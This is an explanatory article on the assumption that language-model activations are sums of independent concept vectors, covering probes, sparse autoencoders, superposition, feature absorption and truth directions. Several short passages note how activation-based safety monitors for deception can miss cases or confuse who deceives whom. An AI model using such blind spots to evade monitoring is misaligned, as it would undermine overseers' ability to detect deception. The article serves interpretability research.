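# The bag-of-concepts assumption in the analysis of language model activations

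## What it means to treat a layer's state as a bag of concepts

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many processing steps called layers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next word. The model's intermediate results are lists of numbers, often thousands long, that mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these lists represent, and they often treat the list at a given layer as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present.

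In its full form, the bag-of-concepts assumption is that a layer's state is a weighted sum of fixed concept vectors, which are independent of one another and have no relations among them. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on a close relative of the assumption, remarked that it is easy to hold such a view without noticing and hard to defend it once someone spells it out. A researcher who extracts a direction for "deception" and takes a high reading on it as a sign that the model is deceiving someone tacitly relies on parts of the assumption. Some of those parts have much better support than others.

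### The state and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps one vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The value of this vector at one layer and one position is the state, or activation vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the token's identity. By the last layer, it has changed so much that multiplying it once by the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score as the possible next token.

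The transformer architecture makes the residual stream a sum. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) expresses the state after a layer as the state before it, plus the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between positions), plus the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (a small network that works on one position at a time). But the terms of this sum are the outputs of components, and one head's output may mix several concepts or hold only part of one. Whether the same total also splits into concept vectors depends on what the model learned in training.

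### Ways of extracting a direction

A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to stand for one concept. The method that needs the least computation is the difference of means, which averages the states from texts that contain the concept, does the same for texts that do not, and subtracts one average from the other. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses this method with 243 texts of each kind per concept, and *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) also rescales the result to a standard length. A direction can also come from a linear probe, a small classifier that gives each number in the state a weight and adjusts the weights on labelled examples until it can tell whether the concept is present. The list of learned weights is the direction.

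A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of vectors and how to rewrite each state as a sum of a few of them. In the notation of *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), an encoder turns the state x into a much longer list of nonnegative coefficients f(x), most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the state as Df(x) + b. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary vectors, or directions, and b is a constant. Someone then names a direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

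Vocabulary lenses use the model's own tokens as names for concepts. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues explain in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) that the logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer. The tuned lens first learns a correction that maps the middle layer onto the last one. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives each token a direction based on how much a small push to the state changes, on average, the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later in the text.

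### Adding the concepts up

In symbols, the assumption starts from

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where h is the state, each v is the vector for one concept, and each a is a weight: how strongly the concept is present, or just 1 for present and 0 for absent. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use this as the simplest setting in which to think about how networks combine representations.

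*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Let the vector for "dogs" be [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" be [0.6, 1.8]. With both weights at 1, the state for "dogs jump" is [2.0 + 0.6, −0.3 + 1.8], or [2.6, 1.5]. The state for "jump dogs" is also [2.6, 1.5], because addition ignores order. This matters little for these phrases, but "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" also get identical states, even though they report different events. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck.

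The formula can represent word order through its weights. If the earlier word has a weight of 1 and the later word 0.5, "dogs jump" becomes [2.3, 0.6] and "jump dogs" becomes [1.6, 1.65]. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* studies a toy transformer that does something similar. It has no separate feature for order and represents order in the relative sizes of the features it does have. The bag reading is stricter than the formula because it assumes that each weight measures only how much of a concept is present.

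"Bag of words" is an old term in text processing for a document represented only by its word counts. Wattenberg and Viégas adapted it in 2024 when they wrote of a "bag of features" model and asked what structure networks might have beyond it. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024), used "bag-of-concept" for a sum of nearly perpendicular concept vectors, which a designer might build on purpose. The sum stays similar to each vector in it, so a later step can check for any one of them. Dawlah and colleagues use the phrase for a possible defect. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" involve the same four concepts, and a safety monitor that reads only a bag cannot tell them apart. Telling them apart requires binding, the encoding of which item goes with which role, and Gurnee and colleagues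 had left open whether their lens's readout reflects any binding.

A state with n numbers has room for only n orthogonal (exactly perpendicular) directions. In superposition, a model stores more than n concepts by using directions that are not all orthogonal. This can work because a high-dimensional space has room for very many nearly orthogonal directions, and because most concepts are absent most of the time. Wattenberg and Viégas note that under these two conditions, the dot product of the state with a concept's length-1 vector (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) is close to that concept's weight. The error, called interference, comes from other active concepts. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that most research on superposition has used idealized settings, where concepts are rare and uncorrelated.

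The bag-of-concepts assumption is appealing partly because it makes analysis simple. A difference of means takes only two averages and a subtraction, and the analysis produces a list of named items that anyone can read. The approach also often works. Researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists similar successes for film-review sentiment, latitude and longitude, political leaning and refusal. Even McCoy and colleagues, whose own proposal goes beyond a plain sum, credit the summed-vector picture with unifying word analogies, linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

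### The claims inside the formula

The assumption combines claims that can fail separately. The most basic is that the state is a sum of concepts, with little left unexplained. A sparse autoencoder tests this only weakly. Knittel and colleagues observe that a large enough autoencoder could approximate any state, for instance by giving every training input its own "feature", and a good reconstruction of that kind would provide no information about concepts.

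The formula also gives each concept the same vector in every context. Smith doubts that this holds in general, because a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that use may change from place to place. Wattenberg and Viégas describe one way it could fail. Suppose a layer adds to each position a transformed copy of the previous position's state, so that a position with state t, preceded by one with state s, ends up with t + As, where A is a matrix. If the model has a vector v for toxic content, it now also has a vector Av for toxic content one token back. A probe might find v, Av, or a mixture, depending on which tokens the researcher sampled. The vector that best predicts toxic text also need not be the one that best suppresses it. Their example is hypothetical, but they cite several reports of real systems in which the best vectors for predicting and for steering differ.

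Treating a layer's state as a bag of concepts also assumes that no relations hold among the concepts. A defender can try to keep this assumption by enlarging the list of concepts. If cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object each count as a concept with its own vector, the list can distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the model would have to learn an independent vector for every pairing of a word with a position; ten thousand nouns in five roles would take fifty thousand vectors. Smith's essay gives a smaller example. A model that stores colour and shape separately needs six vectors for three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with too many directions may still return nine, one for each coloured shape, and the researcher would then have a catalogue of combinations that the model itself composes out of parts.

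What remains is the claim that concepts are independent, and that word covers three different properties.

### Three senses of independence

Two concepts are geometrically independent if their directions are orthogonal, or nearly so. They are statistically independent if the presence of one does not change the probability of the other. They are causally independent if changing one changes neither the other nor the other's effects on the model's behavior. Evidence for one of these properties is not enough to establish the others. Three small constructions, each with two concepts in two dimensions, show that having two of the properties does not guarantee the third.

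Suppose a layer represents thunder as [1.0, 0.0] and lightning as [0.0, 1.0], and later layers read each number separately. The directions are orthogonal, and adding one concept does not affect the other. But thunder and lightning often occur together in text. If thunder is present in 90% of passages with lightning and 10% of passages without it, the average state is [0.9, 1.0] with lightning and [0.1, 0.0] without. A difference of means then gives [0.8, 1.0] as the direction for lightning, instead of the correct [0.0, 1.0]. A researcher who uses this vector for steering (adding it to the state to change the model's output) will add nearly as much thunder as lightning.

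Even when two concepts lie on orthogonal axes and occur independently, the effect of adding one can depend on whether the other is present. Researchers call this dependence an interaction. For example, if the concepts have weights a and b, a unit in the next layer might output a + b − 1 when that number is positive, and 0 otherwise. If each weight is 1 when its concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the unit outputs 1 only when both concepts are present. Knittel and colleagues describe this arrangement as a way for the perceptron layers of a transformer to compute "and".

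For the remaining combination, let "red" be [1.0, 0.0] and "round" be [0.6, 0.8], and again let them occur independently. Their cosine is 0.6, on a scale where orthogonal vectors have a cosine of 0 and vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1. Later layers can still separate the two concepts. If they read red with the weights [1.0, −0.75] and round with [0.0, 1.25], each reading gives 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other, so the two are causally independent. A researcher who instead takes the dot product of the red vector with a state that contains only round gets 0.6, because of interference that affects the researcher's measurement but not the model's computation.

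The angle between two concepts' directions is therefore weak evidence about causes, though researchers have debated this in print. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, define concepts through counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept, and connect that definition to both probing and steering. Lee and colleagues describe a result from the same line of work: if angles are measured in a suitably altered way, concepts that one can vary separately have orthogonal directions. They also report the objection that even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, which weakens the result.

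Averages of measured angles can mislead in the opposite way, by making vectors look closer to orthogonal than they are. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracted vectors for 500 concepts from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google whose states have 5,376 numbers. It used a version of the difference of means, taking the state for the prompt "Tell me about" plus the concept word and subtracting the average over 100 unrelated nouns. Cosines between pairs averaged only 0.032, but their standard deviation was 0.281, some twenty times the roughly 0.014 expected for random directions in that many dimensions. Positive and negative cosines cancel in the average, so it is near zero even though many individual pairs have cosines well away from zero.

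### The weak and strong linear representation hypotheses

Most of the debate in the technical literature is about a related claim, the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and counted 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

Smith distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some of the concepts a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are. Smith regards the weak version as well supported and the strong one as probably false, and adds that sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the strong version is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version. Days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, and the numbers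 in addition problems lie on a spiral in several others. The seven days share one plane, where each day is an angle and neighbouring days have overlapping vectors. The days therefore don't each have an independent vector, although the plane as a whole could still be one term in a larger sum.

The weak version has the opposite problem, because no finding can refute it. If a researcher shows that a concept has no direction, a defender can reply that the weak version covers only some concepts and that this was never one of them.

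The bag-of-concepts assumption is stronger than both the weak and the strong hypothesis. The weak hypothesis covers a few concepts and leaves the rest of the state unspecified. The strong one covers every concept, but it allows concepts to depend on one another and allows relations between them, since a network could in principle have a direction for cats-as-subject. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses "strong version" for a claim closer to the bag, that each state decomposes into a sparse sum of features from one large shared dictionary. This adds the sum and the fixed vectors, but not independence or the absence of relations. A counterexample to the strong hypothesis is therefore also evidence against the bag-of-concepts assumption, but evidence for either hypothesis leaves much of the assumption unsupported.

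### What a successful probe establishes

A linear probe that detects a concept with 99% accuracy on unseen states shows only that the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides the states with the concept from those without it. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish this from two other properties. A consistent direction means that changing only the concept always moves the state along the same line, though the distance may vary. Additive decomposition, which the formula requires, means that the change is exactly the same vector every time.

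A probe can detect a concept reliably even when the concept changes the state differently in different contexts. Suppose the concept moves the state from [−1.0, 0.0] to [1.0, 2.0] in news articles, and from [−1.0, 0.0] to [1.0, −2.0] in fiction. A probe that checks whether the first number is positive is always right, but the change is [2.0, 2.0] in news and [2.0, −2.0] in fiction, and these vectors are orthogonal. Adding the news vector to the initial fiction state gives [1.0, 2.0], a state that occurs only in news. If the changes were instead [1.0, 0.0] and [3.0, 0.0], they would have the same direction but different lengths, so there would still be no single vector to represent the concept in the sum.

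Something like this happens in real networks, at least in the 46 image models that Sonthalia and colleagues examined. They tested whether the change from two to three points the same way in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within one kind of picture, the direction was consistent above chance in every case, but it carried over to another kind in only 46.9% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the direction was consistent within one kind of picture in 97.8% of cases and carried over to another kind in 18.3%. Language models may do better because text uses the same word for the shared concept, whereas nothing comparable links a photograph of three fingers to a handwritten 3. The shared word is a reason to test whether a direction found in one kind of text carries over to another, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

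A failed probe can also mislead, because the model may store the information linearly under a different description of the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that looked in its states for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which might have suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly. Linear probes for "my" piece versus "your" piece reached 99%.

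Finding a concept with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in model states, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still warn readers to be careful about what they infer from its presence. Knittel and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-2, where the separability of a selection of concepts does not show that the model computes with nearly orthogonal concept vectors. Lee and colleagues build the distinction into their proposed form of the hypothesis, in which a claim has to name the model, the place in it, the concept and the set of inputs, and then say whether it concerns how a representation is formed or how it is used. By that standard, "the model represents deception as a direction" is too loose to test. A testable claim about formation would be "At layer 20 of this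 model, a linear probe separates deceptive from honest replies on this dataset." To support a claim about use, a researcher has to change the state along the direction and check that the model's output changes as it would if the concept itself had changed.

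## Superposition in a small network trained on bags of words

The simplest way to read a concept from a state is to take the dot product of the state with the concept's vector. If every vector has length 1 and the state really is a weighted sum, the reading for concept i is

h · vᵢ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other active concepts. The first term is the weight that the researcher wants. The second is the interference. Each other concept adds its own weight times the cosine of the angle between its direction and vᵢ, so absent concepts and orthogonal ones add nothing.

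Three concepts in a plane show how large this term can get. Their vectors, v₁ = [1.00, 0.00], v₂ = [−0.50, 0.87] and v₃ = [−0.50, −0.87], have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first concept is present, with a weight of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two are present, each with a weight of 1, the state is [0.50, 0.87]. The reading is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for each of them and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 for the third, so the absent concept has the reading furthest from zero. If all three are present with a weight of 1, the vectors sum to zero, which is also the state when no concept is present.

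A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, corrects some of these errors. With one concept present, the readings become 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. With two present, they become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right concepts show up at half strength. With all three present, the readings are already 0 before the ReLU, so it can't recover any of them. Storing three concepts in two dimensions therefore works well only if they rarely occur together.

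### Interference as noise

Elhage and colleagues described roughly this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small autoencoders, which compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. In their account, as Prieto and colleagues summarize it, interference comes from unrelated concepts and carries no information about the one being read. The network keeps interference small by spreading the vectors out, sometimes in regular shapes like the triangle above and sometimes in opposite pairs, where each feature produces a negative reading for the other. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias (a constant added before the ReLU) removes small positive interference.

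Elhage and colleagues also tried features that were correlated in pairs. Words in real text co-occur in much richer patterns, and Prieto and colleagues wanted to know how those patterns affect the geometry.

### Training on real co-occurrence

They kept the 2022 architecture and changed the data. They took the 10,000 most frequent words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out stop words and prepositions. They then turned each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words appeared in it, which gave about 1.6 million lists for training and 180,000 for validation. They called this set-up Bag-of-Words Superposition. Each input is strictly a bag, with no order, grammar or counts, but the words in it are not independent. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

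The network has one vector wᵢ for each word, and its state is the sum of the vectors for the words present. To rebuild the list, it reads each word with the same vector:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wⱼ · wᵢ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, f̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of fᵢ, ‖wᵢ‖² is the squared length of the word's vector, and bᵢ is the bias. The sum in the middle is the same interference term as before, except that the vectors can now have any length. Training reduces the squared difference between f and f̂.

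Training might keep some interference between two words that almost always appear together. Suppose the state is a single number and each word's vector is 0.71. When both words are present, the state is 1.41, and the readout for each word is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. Half of each readout comes from the word itself and half from the other word. If only one word were present, both readouts would be 0.5, and the network could not tell which word it was. But this rarely happens, so the error adds little to the average loss.

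Prieto and colleagues derive the general version for a network without the ReLU. The best such network projects the data onto its principal components, the directions along which the lists vary most. If the data vary along no more than m directions, where m is the number of values in the network's state, the interference on word i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, with each feature measured from its average. This is the part of the signal that the word's own vector does not supply. Real text fits into a few directions only approximately, and the leftover variation produces false positives, which the ReLU and the negative bias can still suppress. A single network can therefore use some interference and filter out the rest.

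Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours the overlapping solution. A network that filters out all interference needs a vector of length about 1 for every word it stores, so storing 10,000 words would make the sum about 10,000. The projection needs a sum of only m, which was 1,000 in one of the networks. A small state has a similar effect. In a synthetic test with 12 features whose correlations ran in a cycle, networks with fewer than six numbers in the state arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten numbers arranged them in opposite pairs, and networks with twelve gave each feature its own dimension.

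### Clusters, circles and the Beatles

In the network trained on Wikipedia, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports, when the state had only 200 numbers. The clusters faded when the state had 800 numbers, but came back at that size when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, and the angles between them follow how often the months appear in the same passages. January, for example, appears with February and December more often than with August. No two month vectors were orthogonal, but a decoder without a ReLU recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98 (1 means perfect recovery).

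The network places "Christmas" near the winter months. If the input contains only that word, the network reconstructs it at 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation passages that contain it, the other words bring the reconstruction closer to 1. The reconstruction of "Beatles", which is too rare to get much space of its own, depends even more on other words. The network barely reconstructs it when it appears alone, but its R² across real passages is above 0.5 because the band members' surnames and other related words help. The bias and the ReLU keep the network from reconstructing "Beatles" whenever those related words appear without it, but they also weaken the reconstruction when the word appears in an unusual context.

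These results complicate a standard counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, the circle of weekdays in GPT-2. Prieto and colleagues also found a circle of weekdays in a network trained on a second collection of web text, even though each day was a separate yes-or-no input feature with its own vector. A circle can therefore result from compressing correlated one-dimensional features.

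Geometric structure like the months' circle can also arise without differences in co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities co-occurred equally often. The city vectors still formed a map, because the network had learned coordinates and used them. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. A plot of the vectors alone would not show whether their arrangement reflects co-occurrence in the data, as the months' circle does, or numbers that the network computes with, as the map does.

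A bag-of-words autoencoder is very different from a language model. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and circle in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list the words seen so far, which is also a bag task. The experiment shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce this geometry, but not that co-occurrence produced it in GPT-2.

### How many concepts fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store m concepts when their directions can overlap and at most k are active at once. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the state is a weighted sum of concept vectors. The second, linear accessibility, is that each concept also has a probe vector whose dot product with the state gives the concept's weight to within some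 error ε.

Older results from compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that if the decoder may use only dot products, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, again up to a constant that depends on ε.

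The k² arises because interference adds up. If each active concept can shift a reading by up to μ, then k of them can shift it by up to kμ, so to keep the error below ε, every pair of directions needs a dot product below ε/k. Random directions in n dimensions have dot products of around 1/√n, so n has to grow with k²/ε². The factor log m arises because every pair must meet this limit at once. The lower bound holds because, with too few dimensions, some probe vector must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and a state that contains those k concepts shifts the reading by more than ε. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe does not improve the growth rate.

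By the upper bound, going from a million concepts to a trillion only doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling the number active at once quadruples them. This supports the idea that a layer can store far more concepts than it has dimensions, but the bounds give only growth rates, not a count for any real model. With a million concepts, 20 active at once and an error of 0.5, the construction in the proof needs about 88,000 dimensions, many times the 5,376 of Gemma-3-27B. It needs so many because it covers the worst case, in which all the active concepts shift the reading in the same direction, and because it has to work for every combination of k concepts, including combinations that never occur. The autoencoder that reads "Christmas" with help from "December" doesn't meet this standard, since it does well on common combinations and badly on unusual ones.

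### Writing vectors and reading vectors

The lower bound was hard to prove because a concept's probe vector need not be the vector that the model adds to the state. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts, cat and happy. Their added vectors are at an acute angle, so using cat's added vector as its probe would pick up some of happy. But each concept's actual probe is orthogonal to the other concept's added vector, so both readings are exact. The red and round vectors in the earlier example worked the same way.

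Clean reading requires each concept's probe to be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' writing vectors, but the writing vectors can overlap with one another almost without limit. For example, suppose the vectors cᵢ have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, and two more length-1 vectors, p and q, are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ. If concept i has writing vector cᵢ + 3p and probe cᵢ + 3q, then any two writing vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, but a concept's writing vector and its own probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. The readings are still accurate because p and q add almost nothing to the product of a probe and a writing vector. Garg and colleagues also show that this geometry needs long vectors. If all the vectors have length 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each concept's writing vector and probe nearly coincide, and the vectors of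 different concepts are nearly orthogonal.

### What a learned dictionary does with nested concepts

For each entry in its dictionary, called a latent, a sparse autoencoder learns an encoder vector for reading and a decoder vector for writing. Training also pushes the autoencoder to use few latents at a time, which can distort the dictionary when one concept implies another.

Let s be a direction for "starts with S" and t a direction for everything else about the word "short". On that word, the state contains s + t. A dictionary with separate entries for s and t needs two active latents to reconstruct the state. A dictionary with entries for s and s + t needs only one, if the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this outcome feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because the latent for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S"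 feature.

They found this example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word itself fires instead. The second latent's decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the second latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent, and the effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the S direction from it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, hundreds in all. They also isolated a cause using a toy autoencoder that recovered four independent features perfectly. When they made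 one feature occur only in the presence of another, at the same overall rate as before, absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two features.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when storing a shared parent direction gives a lower loss than storing its children separately. In their model, each of k active children has the parent's direction plus an independent part of length α, and every active latent adds λ to the loss. Storing the children separately gives a loss of λk, with no error. Storing only the parent gives λ plus an error of α²k, which is lower once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). If α² is 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two active children and 0.625 for five. This is absorption in a different sense from that of the 2024 paper, since here the parent's latent replaces the children's. Autoencoders trained on synthetic data switched close to the predicted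 point in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, families of nouns also followed the predicted ordering, including families that Zhang and colleagues had held back for testing. They chose this family-level measure after finding that their preregistered one depended mostly on family size, so the held-back families are the main evidence.

Correlation can distort a dictionary even when neither concept implies the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied autoencoders with fewer latents than features. In one toy case, the state is f₁ in 30% of samples, f₁ + f₂ in 10% and zero otherwise, and there is only one latent. If the latent's vector is f₁, the average squared error is 0.10. If the vector has 0.3 parts of f₂ for every part of f₁, the error falls to 0.07. Training therefore favors the mixture, and a stronger penalty on active latents does not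 help, because the mixed latent is active no more often than the pure one. When two features tend not to occur together, the latent's vector includes a negative amount of the second.

One test for hedging in Gemma-2-2b added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. If the old latents had not already contained parts of the features the new latents learned, training would have had nothing to remove from them. Hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 latents to 65,536 but never reached zero. A separate trial added one latent, which learned to track the loading of style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along this new direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

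Absorption gets worse in wide autoencoders and hedging gets worse in narrow ones, so changing the size of the dictionary cannot solve both problems. Matryoshka autoencoders require the first few latents to reconstruct the state on their own. This reduces absorption, but those latents act as a very narrow autoencoder and hedge more. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner levels less weight in training so that the two errors would partly cancel. This improved most of their measures, but one improved with the opposite change in weighting, which they could not fully explain. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) instead build parent and child pairs into the dictionary. They require the child to fire only when the parent does, and they also require a functional link between the two in the reconstruction. They report that their method finds many more such pairs than existing autoencoders.

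Autoencoders fall short even when the features are known to be directions, which may not be true of the concepts in real models. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested them on artificial states in 768 dimensions, built from 16,384 known features that were directions by construction, with realistic correlations and hierarchies. The best autoencoders, of the matryoshka type, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features that their latents matched best (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had the advantage of labels, and the autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, on the reasoning that real autoencoders are always too small as well. But the probes showed that the information could be read linearly from the states, so the shortfall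 came from the autoencoders.

The type of autoencoder that reconstructed these states best was poor at recovering the features, so good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and number of active latents. Three common designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, although a fourth recovered nearly all of them when the data had a simpler form. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) interprets its own null result as a gap between what is recoverable in principle and what autoencoders recover, not as proof that recovery is impossible.

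### Interpreting a reading or a small angle

Suppose a direction for deception gives a reading of 0.3 on a conversation about poker. The model may be representing deception weakly, or it may be representing bluffing, secrecy and competition, whose directions each overlap a little with the one for deception. The reading alone can't distinguish these cases, so it helps to measure the direction on texts that contain the concepts that usually accompany deception but no deception itself, such as honest explanations of poker strategy. If those texts also read 0.3, the original reading is no evidence of deception. Random text is a poor comparison because it rarely contains those accompanying concepts.

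Negative and zero readings also need careful interpretation. The −1 in the triangle came from two other concepts, not from an opposite of the third. A sparse autoencoder's latent can be exactly 0 when its concept is present, as the "starts with S" latent was on "short". A safety monitor that relies on a single latent to detect deception could miss cases in a similar way, and these would be hard to find by looking at examples where the latent fires.

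When two concepts have neighbouring directions, a dot product with one direction will pick up some of the other. The model may still keep the concepts separate, because it may read them with other vectors, as with cat and happy. The concepts also need not be similar in meaning, since words can become neighbours just by appearing in the same passages. The extraction method can add overlap too, through hedging or because a difference of means mixes correlated concepts. Even a sensible neighbourhood is weak evidence that the model represents a concept well. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered with words of related meaning, so a rare medical term could sit among other medical terms even though the network could barely detect its presence in the text.

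## How negation changes the direction for truth

Interference causes errors even when every concept has one fixed vector. A different problem arises if a concept's vector changes when another concept is present. A direction extracted from one kind of text can then fail on another kind, or produce the opposite result. Truth is a well-studied example, because inserting "not" into a sentence reverses whether it is true and changes little else.

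### A test with four states

Take two yes-or-no concepts, A and B. Let h(1,0) be the average state when A is present and B is absent, and write the other three combinations in the same way. If the state is a sum of fixed vectors, A adds the same vector whether or not B is present, so h(1,1) − h(0,1) equals h(1,0) − h(0,0). Moving everything to one side gives

h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0) = 0

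If the result is not zero, it is the interaction vector. One can describe it as the change in A's vector when B is present, the change in B's vector when A is present, or an extra vector that the state contains only when both are present. The arithmetic is the same for all three descriptions, so the four averages are not evidence for one over another. The averages also never cancel exactly in real data, so a researcher has to compare the remainder with the remainders obtained by randomly relabelling the texts.

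For example, suppose the state with neither concept is [1, 1], A adds [2, 0] and B adds [1, 2]. The four states are then [1, 1], [3, 1], [2, 3] and [4, 3], which are the corners of a parallelogram. One diagonal joins "neither" to "both", the other joins "only A" to "only B", and they cross at [2.5, 2]. A linear probe for "exactly one of the two", known as exclusive or (XOR), would have to put "only A" and "only B" on one side of a flat boundary and "neither" and "both" on the other. If two points are on the same side of a flat boundary, so is every point between them. The crossing point would therefore have to be on both sides, so no such probe exists. Extra dimensions don't help, because the four points still lie in one plane. A linear probe can get at most three corners right, which is 75% accuracy if the four cases are equally common.

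A probe that beats 75% is therefore evidence of an additional vector for the combination. If the state holds A, B and "A and B" separately, a probe can compute XOR as A plus B minus twice "A and B". But a failed XOR probe does not rule out an interaction. If the state with both concepts were [4, 5] instead of [4, 3], the interaction would be [0, 2], but the diagonals would still cross at [2.2, 2.6], so no linear probe could compute XOR.

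### Two directions for truth

Researchers had known for some time that classifiers trained on the states of affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation. They used true and false statements on six topics, including city locations, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, together with versions that contain "not". They recorded the state at the last token of each statement in six open models, and worked mainly with layer 12 of Meta's LLaMA3-8B. Their formula for the state is

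h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average state for that topic and polarity. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

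Bürger and colleagues measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means perfect separation in reverse. On topics not used to fit the directions, the AUROC for t_G was close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while for t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The two directions accounted for over 60% of the variance related to truth, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw states. They found no third large direction when they added German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or", but they claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

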